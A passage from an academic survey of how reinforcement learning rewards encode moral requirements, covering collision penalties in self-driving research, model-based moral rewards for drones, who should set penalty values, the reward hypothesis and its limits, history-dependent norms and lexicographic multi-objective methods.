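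Designers have a practical reason to keep the penalty low, because a large one can keep a learning car parked, just as it can keep a delivery drone on the ground. Knox and colleagues propose starting with a small penalty and raising it as the car improves, but the designer still has to know how high to raise it.

### Driving rewards since 2025

The numbers in recent papers vary just as much. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) deducts 50 points for a collision and gives 100 for reaching the goal, while *Advanced Longitudinal Control and Collision Avoidance for High-Risk Edge Cases* (2025) suggests a collision penalty of around 3,000. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) deducts 0.75 for a collision and gives 1 for arriving, and the car can continue after a crash. A car that crashes once and then arrives earns 0.25, more than it would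 by staying parked.

The reward function in *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) deducts 10 points for hitting a vehicle, 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, and 15 for leaving the road, and adds 25 for arriving. Going by these figures alone, hitting a pedestrian is one and a half times as bad as hitting a car, and a driver gains nothing by swerving off an otherwise empty road to avoid a cyclist.

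Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, tried to get rid of most of the numbers. They had found that a popular reward, which adds up separate terms for speed, position and direction, sometimes taught cars to wait at green lights, because a car earned points for standing still at a red one. They replaced it with

$$r_t = RC_t \prod p_t - T$$

$RC_t$ is the percentage of the route the car covers in that step. Each $p_t$ is a factor between 0 and 1 that reduces the reward when the car commits a lesser fault, such as speeding. $T$ is 1 if the car collides with something or runs a red light, and either also ends the trip. This reward worked much better than the older ones. The planner trained with it beat two earlier learned planners by 42 and 57 points on CARLA's driving score.

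But it still fails the parked-car check. A car that crashes halfway earns about $50 - 1 = 49$ points, and a parked car earns 0. Jaeger and colleagues keep $T$ small so that an untrained car doesn't learn to avoid driving, and they rely on the loss of points for the rest of the route to deter crashes. As a result, a collision loses fewer points as the trip goes on. Ignoring discounting, a crash loses 91 points when the car has covered 10 per cent of the route and 11 points when it has covered 90 per cent, although a pedestrian near the destination matters as much as one near the start. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) limits this effect by setting the return for a 3.2-second stretch to −5 if the car collides during it, so progress within that stretch can't make up for the crash.

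Designers can also put off choosing the number. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, followed an earlier system called Gigaflow and gave each simulated car its own collision penalty. The penalty is a coefficient drawn at random between 0 and 1, multiplied by a factor that grows with speed, and the neural network receives the coefficient as an input. At the highest setting, a car loses 2 points for a collision at 10 metres per second, as much as it earns for reaching eight waypoints. After training, a designer can change the coefficient without retraining the car, and somebody other than the programmers could choose the setting within the range they fixed.

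Better rewards reduce crashes. In dense traffic, the best reward in *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) produced a collision rate of 38.8 per cent, compared with about 62 per cent for two other versions, but even the lower rate is very high. Tests can also make a reward look better than it is. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), cars trained on either a simple reward or a more complex one rarely crash among copies of themselves, but they crash more often when the other cars follow a standard rule-based traffic model.

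### Taking the numbers from a scientific model

A designer could ask people who already measure a harm instead of guessing how bad it is. Medical researchers have estimated how survival after a cardiac arrest falls with time, and ecologists have equations for how populations of predators and prey change. Rigley and colleagues used models like these as moral rewards and compared them with rewards set by hand.

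They set up three tasks for a drone, each on five grids of 20 by 20 squares with random start and end points. On each grid, they trained five agents, each with its own hand-set reward function, which one programmer adjusted from round to round. They trained a sixth agent with a reward taken from a model, for a total of 90 runs. The agents trained on the model's reward also received 50 points for reaching the end.

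In the first task, the drone carries a defibrillator to someone in cardiac arrest. The model gives the patient's chance of survival if defibrillation comes after $t$ minutes:

$$ESR(t) = 0.549\,t^{-0.584}$$

The reward for entering a square is the chance of survival from there minus the highest chance on the grid, so it is never positive. The chance of survival is 55 per cent at one minute, 37 per cent at two and 14 per cent at ten. The second minute lowers it by 18 percentage points, but the eleventh lowers it by less than one, so no fixed penalty for a minute's delay, whether 10 points or 50, is right.

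In these tests, though, the curve made no difference. The model-based agent did better than the average hand-set agent but only tied with the best, which lost 1 point for every square. Only the patient's chances were at stake, and they are highest when the drone takes the shortest route. Any steady penalty for time will lead it to do that. The shape of the curve would matter if the drone had to weigh a minute's delay against another harm, such as flying low over a school playground.

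The second task sends the drone across a game reserve, where it may scare animals away. The model is a version of the Lotka–Volterra equations:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = rx\left(1 - \frac{x}{K}\right) - axy, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = \beta xy - Dy$$

Here $x$ is the number of prey and $y$ the number of predators. Prey multiply at rate $r$ up to the number $K$ that the land can support, and $a$ sets how many of them the predators kill. Predators increase with the prey available, at a rate set by $\beta$, and die at rate $D$. The reward compares the ecosystem the model predicts with the drone present to the one it predicts without it:

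$$R = -\sqrt{(LV_{ideal} - LV_{real})^2}$$

This is the size of the difference with a minus sign. The hand-set rewards instead deducted 10 or 50 points when the drone entered a square where it would scare animals away. The model-based agents caused no disturbance on any of the five grids, and the agents with hand-set rewards caused significantly more.

In the third task, the drone delivers aid after a disaster. Three equations predict deaths, the number of people affected and the cost of damage from each area's wealth, size and population. Rigley and colleagues multiplied the three predictions together and subtracted the highest value on the grid. The programmer instead gave 10, 50 or 100 points for visiting one of five badly hit areas. The model-based agent relieved more damage in total than the average for the hand-set agents on four grids, and more per square on three. The best hand-set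 agent still beat the model-based agent on some grids.

### Does the model beat a good guess?

Rigley and colleagues conclude that models are more consistent than hand-set numbers and better on average. Comparing with the average favors the models, since a designer who tries five rewards will use the best of them. However, the best one may change from grid to grid, in which case the designer couldn't know it in advance, and the results did vary a lot. All the hand-set numbers also came from one programmer, and another might have done better or worse.

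The wildlife result may look like the clearest win partly because one of its two measures, the change in predator and prey dynamics, was nearly the same quantity that the model-based agent received as its reward. The hand-set average also includes some poor guesses. The programmer's first attempt deducted 10 points for a disturbance and gave 100 for reaching the end, with a discount factor of 0.9. With those numbers, a two-step detour just before the end cuts the final reward from 100 to 81, so the drone scores higher by disturbing the animals.

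The most successful hand-set version deducted 50 points for disturbing animals and gave 10 for reaching the end. Because each step loses at most 1 point, a detour can lose no more than 20 in total, so disturbing animals is never worthwhile if a clear route exists. The programmer could have worked this out beforehand with the break-even rule. A fairer test would compare the model with a calculated penalty.

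In the disaster reward, Rigley and colleagues subtracted the highest value so that the drone wouldn't circle over the neediest areas forever. This makes almost every square's reward negative, so the drone can score higher by visiting fewer places, even though each visit helps someone.

The models are good at settling questions of fact. Researchers can measure how fast a patient's chances fall, so a programmer shouldn't have to guess. Rigley and colleagues describe this as cutting out "the error-prone middle human", but say clearly that people still choose the moral principles. They also concede that the designer has to pick a suitable model and a final reward. Those choices involve a good deal of moral judgement.

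The final reward of 50 matters far more in the defibrillator task than in the disaster task. In the defibrillator task, the drone loses less than 0.55 points per step, so 50 is more than it could lose on any direct flight. In the disaster task, the constants in the three equations alone multiply to about 3.6 trillion, so by the published formula 50 points hardly count.

Multiplying the three kinds of damage is a moral choice too, because doubling the cost of the damage then raises an area's priority exactly as much as doubling the deaths. If two areas have the same number of people affected, one with 10 predicted deaths and a damage cost of 400 ranks equal to one with 20 deaths and a cost of 200. Rigley and colleagues simply assume that the three matter equally. The wildlife model measures populations and leaves out how frightened each animal is. Someone who cares about individual animals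 would want a different model, and ecology can't settle which is right.

### Who should choose?

One objection to letting programmers choose the numbers is that they may know too little about cardiac arrest or wildlife, and scientific models help with that. A separate objection is that nobody gave them the authority. Knox and colleagues list the people with a stake in how a car drives, including passengers, manufacturers, regulators, cyclists, pedestrians and local residents, and note that the weight each should get may differ from place to place. A cardiologist's expertise doesn't confer this authority either, since knowing about cardiac arrest isn't enough to judge how much danger to schoolchildren a faster delivery would justify.

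Anderson and Anderson wanted designers to consult ethicists, but ethicists disagree. Even a philosopher who had found the correct moral theory might not persuade other reasonable people of it, and building it into machines anyway would impose it on them. Some political philosophers therefore look for a fair way for people to choose principles while they continue to disagree.

One proposal is to start from principles that people already share, even if they hold them for different reasons. Human rights are the usual example. Such principles could support a rule against endangering bystanders to save a few seconds, but they would help little in choosing between values of 10 and 50. People can also agree on a word like "fairness" and mean different things by it.

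The philosopher John Rawls suggested asking what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they would turn out to be. Someone who might be either the patient or a child in the playground has reason to consider the interests of both. They would presumably reject a reward function that scores a crash above staying parked. But two people could reason sincerely behind the veil and still choose different penalties.

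People could vote by each proposing a penalty, and the designer could use the median. This would give the number a legitimacy that a programmer's guess lacks. But a majority may set a low penalty for harm to a minority, so the designer would have to put some protections in place before the vote. Combining people's full rankings of outcomes is harder, because every method breaks at least one of a few conditions that seem reasonable. Combining whole moral theories raises further problems.

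Voting on penalties also has a practical difficulty. If experts can't predict how four numbers will affect behavior on a small grid, we can't expect the public to know how a penalty of 50 will affect driving on a road. Asking people how many crashes they would tolerate, or how much delay they would accept to avoid one, would be more sensible. Engineers could then calculate the penalty, as in the intersection example.

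Governments already publish some figures of this kind. Knox and colleagues suggest using money as the common unit for driving rewards, and point out that the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one statistical death at $11.6 million in 2020. If a passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, a minute is worth about 33 cents, and to save that minute the car should accept an extra risk of up to one in 35 million of killing someone. People who object to making this trade at all can at least find the figure, see which department is responsible for it and campaign to change it. With a car like the one Sisask and colleagues trained, a regulator might be able to set the penalty after training, if the programmers had included a wide enough range.

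## Can one number represent how right or wrong an action is?

A published value for a statistical death may settle who chooses the number, but using it still means treating moral quality as a quantity. An agent that maximises its expected return multiplies rewards by probabilities and adds them up over time. Both operations require the rewards to measure how much worse one action is than another, not only which is worse.

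### A ranking is not a scale

Suppose two designers agree that it is best for the delivery drone to arrive on time, worse for it to arrive late, and worst of all for it to injure a bystander. They write down these rewards:

| Outcome | First designer | Second designer |
|---|---|---|
| On time | 0 | 0 |
| Late | −10 | −10 |
| Injures a bystander | −30 | −200 |

The drone can take a long route that always makes it late, or a short one that has a 90% chance of getting it there on time and a 10% chance of injuring a bystander. The first designer's numbers make the short route worth −3 and the long one −10, so the drone takes the short route. The second designer's numbers make the short route worth −20, so the drone takes the long one. If every outcome were certain, the two drones would always make the same choice, and nobody would notice that the designers disagreed.

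The designers disagree about how bad an injury is relative to lateness. The first designer treats an injury as three times as bad, so their drone will accept up to a one-in-three chance of injuring someone to avoid being late. The second treats it as twenty times as bad, so their drone will accept only up to a one-in-twenty chance.

A ranking is an *ordinal* scale, on which any numbers in the right order work equally well. On an *interval* scale, such as temperature in Celsius, the ratios between gaps are also meaningful, but the zero is arbitrary. On a *ratio* scale, such as length, the zero is meaningful too. An interval scale is enough for a single gamble. If we add 100 to each of the first designer's numbers, the short route is worth 97 and the long one 90, and the drone still takes the short one. But when the agent controls how long the task lasts, adding a constant to the reward at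 every step can change the best policy, so a reward function generally needs a meaningful zero.

It isn't obvious what it would mean for the moral difference between two actions to be three times the difference between two others. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) shows how to express such a comparison as a choice between gambles. Suppose a designer thinks lying is worse than honesty by as much as breaking a promise is worse than keeping it. That designer should be indifferent between a coin toss that yields either honesty or a broken promise and one that yields either a lie or a kept promise. Many people would have no settled opinion about these coin tosses, but writing −5 for both a lie and a broken promise commits them to one.

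Adding rewards up over time is a further commitment. If a lie loses 1 point and an injury 200, then 201 lies are worse than an injury. G. E. Moore warned in 1903 against assuming that the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts, and *Consequentialize This* (Brown, 2011) repeats the warning. Two things that are each good alone may be bad in combination. A drone that reports breaking a fence does well if it has just broken one, but otherwise the report is false. A designer therefore can't give reporting a fixed value and add it to the rest.

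### Right and wrong as yes-or-no categories

Knoks and Slavkovik raise a difficulty that would remain even if everyone agreed on the scale. Philosophers separate *deontic* categories, such as right, wrong, required and forbidden, from *evaluative* ones, such as good, bad and better. Good and bad come in degrees, and an action can be neither. Knoks and Slavkovik adopt the philosopher Selim Berker's account, on which right and wrong don't come in degrees and every action is one or the other.

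A reward comes in degrees, so Knoks and Slavkovik conclude that it can represent an amount of goodness or badness, but not rightness or wrongness. Rightness is determined only after the agent has worked out its best policy, and an action is right if that policy includes it. This makes rightness depend on what else the agent could do. Flying one injured hiker to hospital might be right if the drone has room for only one, but wrong if it has room for two. Knoks and Slavkovik's own table lists right and wrong as not depending on the alternatives, which is hard to reconcile with this test.

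They also object that one number hides the separate reasons for and against an action. Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for dinner and, on the way, you see a child drowning. You should save the child, but the promise still counts for something, and it explains why you owe your friend an apology. A designer might score the rescue at 100 and the broken promise at −5, for a total of 95. A rescue scored at 95 with no promise involved would have the same total, so an agent could not tell from the total that it owes an apology. If asked to justify its action, the agent could only answer that it maximised its reward.

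A designer could keep the 100 and the −5 in a log, which would help with explanations. Knoks and Slavkovik find it more promising to give the agent several reward functions, but they object to ranking them in the same order of importance for every situation.

### Could seriousness supply the degrees?

People say that murder is more wrong than shoplifting, and courts grade offences by seriousness while still treating minor ones as offences. So perhaps the size of a penalty can represent how serious a wrong is, with a penalty of 0 for everything permissible.

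This works better than Knoks and Slavkovik suggest. An agent that maximises only this kind of moral reward will do nothing wrong if it can, because a policy without wrongdoing scores 0 and any policy that involves wrongdoing scores less. The grades matter only when the agent can't avoid every wrong. It then minimises the total seriousness of its wrongs, which is at least a defensible aim.

Once the designer adds a task reward, the drone will tell a small lie that loses 1 point if the lie saves time worth 2 points. But people who call a lie minor usually mean that it deserves little blame, not that anyone may tell it whenever the gain is twice the loss. So a number can represent the seriousness of a wrong, but the prohibition has to come from a rule about how the agent uses the number.

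Measuring by degree suits some norms better than others. Arnold and colleagues contrast taboo-like norms, which people are simply meant not to violate, with aspirations such as kindness to children. People can fulfil such an aspiration to very different extents, from helping a child who has fallen over in the street to finding homes for hundreds of refugee families. A reward that rises with the amount of help fits the aspiration quite naturally, but fits the taboo much less well.

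### The case that one number is enough

Many researchers in reinforcement learning think a single number can express any goal. Richard Sutton, a founder of the field, proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which is that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be well understood as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. Silver, Singh and colleagues, including Sutton, went further in *Reward is enough* (2021) and suggested that intelligence and its associated abilities serve the maximisation of reward. This claim is about intelligence, and an agent could pursue a bad reward very intelligently. But they also hold that one reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk, which are most of what a moral designer would want to include.

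Bowling and colleagues worked out when the reward hypothesis is true. They describe a goal as a set of preferences over *histories*, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories. Under their definitions, a reward function and a discount factor can reproduce these preferences if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

- Completeness: of any two gambles, the designer prefers one or is indifferent between them.
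- Transitivity: a designer who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then a gamble between A and C is better than a gamble between B and C with the same odds.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B better than C, there are some odds at which a gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same event in front of two histories multiplies the gap between them by a discount that depends only on that event.

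The first four are the conditions that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used in the 1940s to show that consistent preferences over gambles can be written as expected utilities. These four conditions are enough to give each whole history a number. An event's reward could then be the amount by which it changes that number, but an agent would need a complete memory of the past to calculate it. The fifth condition lets the designer divide the history's number into rewards that depend only on the present event. These rewards are fixed except for the choice of unit, so they do form a ratio scale.

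Bowling and colleagues present this as a list of conditions the hypothesis requires, and deliberately don't say whether all goals meet them. Some moral requirements may not meet them.

Completeness is doubtful for values such as justice and mercy, which some philosophers consider incomparable. A judge who can't say which of two sentences is better isn't necessarily indifferent between them. If she were, a trivial advantage, such as a slightly shorter form to fill in, ought to decide the matter. An agent with equal rewards for both sentences would choose the one with the shorter form. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis can encode only goals that rule out incomparable and incommensurable values.

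Continuity implies that some small probability of killing a bystander is no worse than being late. This looks wrong to anyone who thinks killing is absolutely forbidden, but every flight carries some such probability, so a designer who rejects continuity altogether has to keep the drone on the ground. The condition therefore seems reasonable for accidental harm. It is harder to accept for deliberate killing, where many people would refuse to call any probability acceptable.

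Independence conflicts with limits on average risk. Suppose a designer allows at most a 2 per cent chance of injury per flight. Route A carries a 1 per cent chance and earns 5 points, while route B carries a 3 per cent chance and earns 10. The designer prefers A because B breaks the limit. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the drone flies. The overall risk falls to 0.5 per cent with A and 1.5 per cent with B. Both are within the limit and B earns more, so the designer now prefers B, a reversal that independence rules out. Bowling and colleagues give a more abstract example of the same reversal and treat it as a sign that such limits don't always fit their notion of a goal. That seems right for the drone, because people under route B are in just as much danger once it takes off.

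The broken fence shows how a moral requirement can violate the fifth condition. Let $t$ be the event in which the drone breaks a fence. Let $A$ be the history in which it reports a broken fence, and $B$ the history in which it flies home in silence. Written out, the condition requires indifference between two gambles:

$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma}(t \cdot A) + \tfrac{\gamma}{1+\gamma}B \;\sim\; \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma}(t \cdot B) + \tfrac{\gamma}{1+\gamma}A$$

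In the left-hand gamble, the drone either breaks a fence and reports it or breaks nothing and flies home. In the right-hand gamble, it either breaks a fence and doesn't report it or reports damage that never happened. The drone is always honest in the first gamble and always dishonest in the second, so nobody who cares about honesty would be indifferent between them, whatever the discount. Letting the agent observe whether its report is true solves the problem, because true and false reports then count as different events and can have different rewards.

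The conditions also depend on how one compares policies over an endless future. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) points out that, under Bowling and colleagues' definition, the preference between two policies' histories may switch back and forth for a long time, provided it eventually settles. If an operator retires the drone before then, the comparison may not show which policy was better.

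### Weighted sums and utilitarianism

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied to Silver and colleagues in *Scalar reward is not enough*. They accept that a weighted sum can combine several objectives, but point out that some compromises never get the highest score, whatever the weights.

Suppose an aid drone can treat ten people in one village, ten in another, or four in each, because flying between them takes time. With a weight of $w$ on the first village and $1-w$ on the second, the three plans score $10w$, $10(1-w)$ and 4. Whatever weights the designer chooses, one of the first two plans scores at least 5, so the drone never divides its time. Tossing a coin to choose the village would give each an expected five treatments, more than the four from sharing, although one village would get nothing.

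This example is a stronger objection to weighted sums than to single numbers. The designer could wait until the end of the trip and reward the drone with the smaller of the two totals. Sharing would then receive a reward of 4, and either of the other plans would receive 0. The state would have to include how many people the drone had treated in each village, but the reward would still be one number.

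Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a precise version of the limit. Suppose a designer has several reward functions and judges policies by the expected return from each. A single reward on the same states can reproduce the designer's ordering of policies only if that ordering comes from a weighted sum. Apart from a few degenerate cases, no single reward reproduces a rule such as "make the lowest return as high as possible" or "meet as many minimum targets as possible". They compare their result to the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem that if a group's preferences follow expected utility and depend only on its members' expected utilities, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of theirs. Utilitarians have long cited that theorem in support of adding up welfare.

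Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, connects reinforcement learning to utilitarianism more directly and treats the connection as a warning. A utilitarian judges an act by how much good it produces, and measures that good by something non-moral, such as pleasure. A reinforcement learning agent judges an action by its expected return, measured in reward. Roff concludes that the agent reasons like a hedonistic act utilitarian, who picks each act by the pleasure it will produce, and is open to the same familiar objections. One is that this reasoning can seem to justify jumping a queue when your time is worth more than other people's, even though there would be no queues if everyone did so.

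Maximising reward resembles utilitarian reasoning in form but not in content. A utilitarian counts everyone's welfare equally, while a reward function counts whatever the designer chooses, such as parcels delivered. Knoks and Slavkovik interpret an ordinary reward function as the agent's self-interest. A designer can also penalise queue-jumping in itself, whatever its effects, which no hedonist would do. But Roff is right that maximising allows anything in the sum to be traded off against the rest, and she suggests that designers look to the constraints philosophers have proposed for the same problem.

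Vamplew and colleagues think the risk of unsafe or unethical behaviour is reason enough to keep the rewards separate, even if one number could produce intelligence. Separate rewards also let an agent adapt quickly when priorities change, because it has already been learning about each objective. But an agent with several rewards still has to choose one action, and Ghasemi and Crowley observe that the rewards alone don't determine which of the reasonable compromises to choose. They wonder whether any ethical method for reinforcement learning can ultimately avoid reducing everything to one number.

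### Can every moral theory be restated as maximising something?

Philosophers have a parallel debate about *consequentialising*, which means taking a moral theory that isn't about consequences and finding a ranking of outcomes that gives the same verdicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* uses the Ten Commandments as an example. A believer may hold that lying is wrong because God forbids it. In the consequentialised version, lying is still wrong, but the reason is that outcomes in which the agent breaks a commandment rank below outcomes in which the agent doesn't.

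The philosopher James Dreier's general recipe, which Brown quotes, is to build whatever features of an action the theory treats as morally relevant into the consequences. If promises are not to be broken, a broken promise counts as a bad consequence. Dreier notes that this doesn't yet specify how to weight the consequences. A designer who writes a penalty for promise-breaking follows the same recipe and still has to decide whether the penalty should be 10 or 50.

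Most people think Abe shouldn't break his promise even if that would stop Bert and Carl from breaking theirs. Counting broken promises gives the opposite result, because two are worse than one. Consequentialisers usually respond by giving each agent a separate ranking, in which the agent's own broken promises count for more. A designer can easily do this with a reward function, by penalising a robot for its own broken promises and ignoring everyone else's.

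The problem returns when all the promises are the robot's own. Suppose each broken promise loses 10 points, and breaking one today would prevent the robot from having to break two later on. With a discount factor of 0.9, the robot breaks today's promise only if the other two would fall due within six steps, a cutoff that no moral theory sets. One way to try to rule out the trade altogether is to make the penalty infinite, since *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* describes an absolute ban on lying as, roughly, infinite disvalue on one's own lies. But an infinite penalty is useless to a learning agent, because a policy with a 1 per cent chance of lying and a policy with a 50 per cent chance would both have an expected return of minus infinity.

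Oddie and Milne (1991), in *Act and value*, connected the question of which moral theories can be represented in terms of value to expectation, the probability-weighted average that a reward maximiser also uses. Working with expectation is more demanding for a designer. Any numbers in the right order will reproduce a theory's verdicts when outcomes are certain, but under uncertainty the relative sizes of the gaps between the numbers must also be right.

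Brown argues that some theories can't be consequentialised even when uncertainty is set aside. He defines consequentialism broadly, as the view that an act is right if and only if it leads to the best available outcome, where an outcome can include everything about the world. This definition still excludes any theory that violates one of three conditions. *Agent neutrality* requires the same ranking for everyone, which excludes a theory on which Abe should care especially about his own promises. *No moral dilemmas* requires at least one right act in every situation, which excludes a theory on which someone can be wrong whatever they do. *Dominance*, together with the other two, must ensure that a theory's verdicts in different choices fit a single ranking. Verdicts for A over B, B over C, and C over A could not fit one.

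A reward designer can ignore the first condition by writing a different reward function for each agent, but the other two still apply. In any finite set of policies, at least one has the highest return, so a rule of maximising reward can rank some options as less bad than others but can't classify them all as wrong.

Even where consequentialising succeeds, it may not achieve much. Brown suggests that the consequentialiser treat "the good" as a technical term for whatever people ought to maximise, but then we have to know which acts are right before we can say what is good. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) describes the same shortcut for rewards. If the designer already knows the right action in every state, a reward of +1 for taking it and −1 for anything else makes the right policy optimal. But this reward gives −1 to both a small discourtesy and a killing, so it can't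 help an agent that sometimes makes mistakes. It also requires the designer to answer every moral question in advance, leaving none for the agent.

### When the right act depends on what came before

The shortcut assumes that each state has one right action. Arnold and colleagues describe a small problem in which it doesn't. They state it with logical symbols, but a hospital robot makes it easier to picture. The robot moves between a pharmacy, a corridor and an isolation ward, and it must obey two norms:

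- After leaving the pharmacy, enter the corridor and then go to the ward.
- After leaving the ward, enter the corridor and then don't go back to the ward.

The robot should therefore travel from the pharmacy through the corridor to the ward, then back through the corridor to the pharmacy, and repeat. In the corridor, the correct direction depends on where the robot has just been. If the state records only that the robot is in the corridor, every policy of the usual kind either always turns towards the ward, always turns towards the pharmacy, or chooses at random with fixed odds.

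Arnold and colleagues say that any such policy will break a norm half the time. That is correct for a robot that tosses a fair coin, but a fixed turn is even worse. A robot that always turns towards the ward gets it right once and then keeps going back into the ward it has just left. A robot that always turns towards the pharmacy never delivers anything. If it turns towards the ward with probability $x$, then in the long run it arrives from the ward with probability $x$ as well, and its failure rate is

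$$x^2 + (1-x)^2$$

This is lowest at $x = 0.5$, where it is one half. No reward on these three states can make the correct behaviour optimal, whatever the size of the penalty, because for any such reward some fixed turn does at least as well as everything else.

David Abel and Michael Littman, who helped devise the Burning Room, later worked on a more general study of such failures with colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote *Reward is enough*. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that some tasks have no suitable reward function that depends only on the present state and action. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any of the four directions will do. If always going left and always going up are both optimal, then so is going left in some squares and up in others, which the task forbids.

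Treating like cases alike has the same structure. Suppose a care robot decides in each of two wards whether visitors may stay late, and the designer doesn't mind which rule it adopts as long as both wards get the same one. Allowing late visits earns $a$ in the first ward and $c$ in the second, while refusing them earns $b$ and $d$. The two fair policies earn $a + c$ and $b + d$, and the two unfair ones earn $a + d$ and $b + c$. Both pairs add up to $a + b + c + d$, so the fair policies can't both earn more than the unfair ones.

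A designer who needs only one fair policy can reward allowing visitors in both wards. The limit matters if the designer wants to let someone else choose between allowing visitors in both wards and in neither, or wants the robot to learn which rule works better. Two separate rewards are enough to express the requirement. One gives a point for allowing visitors in the first ward and deducts a point for allowing them in the second, and the other does the opposite. The designer then accepts only policies for which neither total is negative. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, there are several rewards that together pick it out.

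Abel and colleagues also wrote algorithms that find a suitable reward or report that none exists. They tested one on random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and this became more common as the policies in a set differed more from one another. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even when no single reward works in all of them. So even if a suitable moral reward exists for every test environment, a designer may need different numbers for each.

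In another example, two policies differ only in a state the agent never reaches, so no reward can distinguish them. Bowling and colleagues don't count this as a failure, since the two policies lead to the same events. A virtue ethicist might disagree, because a drone that would film people in their gardens if it flew over them has a worse disposition than one that wouldn't, even if neither ever leaves the industrial estate.

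How serious these results are depends on what the reward needs to do. Skalse and Abate show that for any policy that picks one fixed action in each state, some reward makes that policy optimal. They think a reward needs to do more than this, because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, and the reward then has to rank the imperfect ones correctly. By that standard, they find two more kinds of requirement that an ordinary reward usually can't express.

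One kind of requirement involves caution. Skalse and Abate give the example of preferring a sure 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Similarly, a designer might prefer one certain minor injury to a 1 per cent chance of a hundred, but a fixed penalty per injury scores the two as equal. The other kind concerns what the agent *could* do, such as "you should always be able to return to the start". A drone that crosses a ridge it can't fly back over has broken this rule even if it never needed to come back. A designer who knows the terrain could penalise crossing that ridge, but the penalty would be wrong for a drone with a big enough battery to fly back.

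### Putting the past into the state

The usual reply to examples like the hospital corridor is to add history to the state. If the state records where the robot has just been, "in the corridor from the pharmacy" and "in the corridor from the ward" become two different states, each with one right action. A penalty of 1 for each wrong turn is then enough. The same change works for visiting hours if the robot remembers which rule it applied in the other ward. It also works for some cases of caution, because if the state records how many people have been hurt, each further injury can lose more points than the last.

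Arnold and colleagues call this "moral splitting", and the computation it requires grows quickly. Each yes-or-no fact about the past can double the number of states, so twenty such facts can multiply it by about a million. For an agent to obey every conceivable norm, its state would have to contain its whole history. The agent would then never be in the same state twice, and nothing it learned in one state would apply directly to another. Abel and colleagues give the same reason for doubting that agents can learn from rewards based on the full history. A neural network can treat similar histories alike, but it has to learn which similarities matter, and two histories that differ only in one promise may look almost identical.

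Arnold and colleagues therefore also consider "moral grouping", in which a process combines morally similar histories. They point out that the learning algorithm doesn't supply this process. In practice, the designer has to decide which parts of the past matter before choosing any numbers.

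## Can moral requirements be given priority without guessing a penalty?

Suppose a designer has decided what a delivery drone's state must record and has written a moral reward of −1 for each broken norm. They still have to choose how many points of task reward a broken norm is worth. They may not want to, because they think no number of prompt deliveries makes up for endangering a child. They would rather give the moral reward priority over the task reward.

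Such an ordering is called *lexicographic*, after the way a dictionary sorts words, where the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same. A drone with this ordering considers only the policies with the highest moral return, and from those it picks the one that does the job best.

### Several rewards side by side

*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* calls multi-objective reinforcement learning a popular way to add a moral dimension to a task. This approach keeps the rewards separate, so each policy has a separate return for each objective. A policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another. Usually many policies are Pareto-optimal, from fast and slightly reckless to slow and very careful, so the designer needs a further rule for choosing among them.

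A designer can combine several rewards in a weighted sum or rank them in a lexicographic order. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the example of Isaac Asimov's three Laws of Robotics, which put protecting people before obeying them, and obeying them before the robot's own survival. Its algorithms take a ranked list of rewards, maximise the first, then maximise the second among the policies that do so, and continue down the list. They provably converge, and the designer doesn't have to supply any weights.

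A looser version sets a threshold for each higher objective. Once the agent meets the threshold, it stops improving that objective and turns to the next. This is hard to learn because Q-learning assumes that the best action in a state is the same however the agent got there, and a threshold can break that assumption. For example, a drone that has used up its allowance of risk must be more careful than a drone in the same place that hasn't. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, describe earlier methods for lexicographic tasks as heuristics without guarantees, some of which could fail to reach the goal.

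### Computing the weight

Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, keep the weighted sum but calculate the weight instead of guessing it. They use three reward functions:

- $R_0$ pays for the task.
- $R_N$ gives −1 for each norm the agent breaks, by doing something prohibited or by failing to do something obligatory.
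- $R_E$ gives up to 1 point for a praiseworthy act, and 0 for everything else.

The moral reward is $R_N + R_E$, and the agent trains on $R_0 + w(R_N + R_E)$. The aim is to find a $w$ for which every best policy is also moral. A policy is moral here if it breaks no norms, does as much that is praiseworthy as any policy can, and earns the most task reward possible within those limits.

Write $V_0(\pi)$ for the task return of a policy $\pi$ and $V_M(\pi)$ for its moral return. Let $\pi^*$ be the moral policy and $\rho$ a rival with a lower moral return. The agent prefers $\pi^*$ if

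$$V_0(\pi^*) + wV_M(\pi^*) > V_0(\rho) + wV_M(\rho)$$

Moving the task terms to one side and the moral terms to the other gives

$$w > \frac{V_0(\rho) - V_0(\pi^*)}{V_M(\pi^*) - V_M(\rho)}$$

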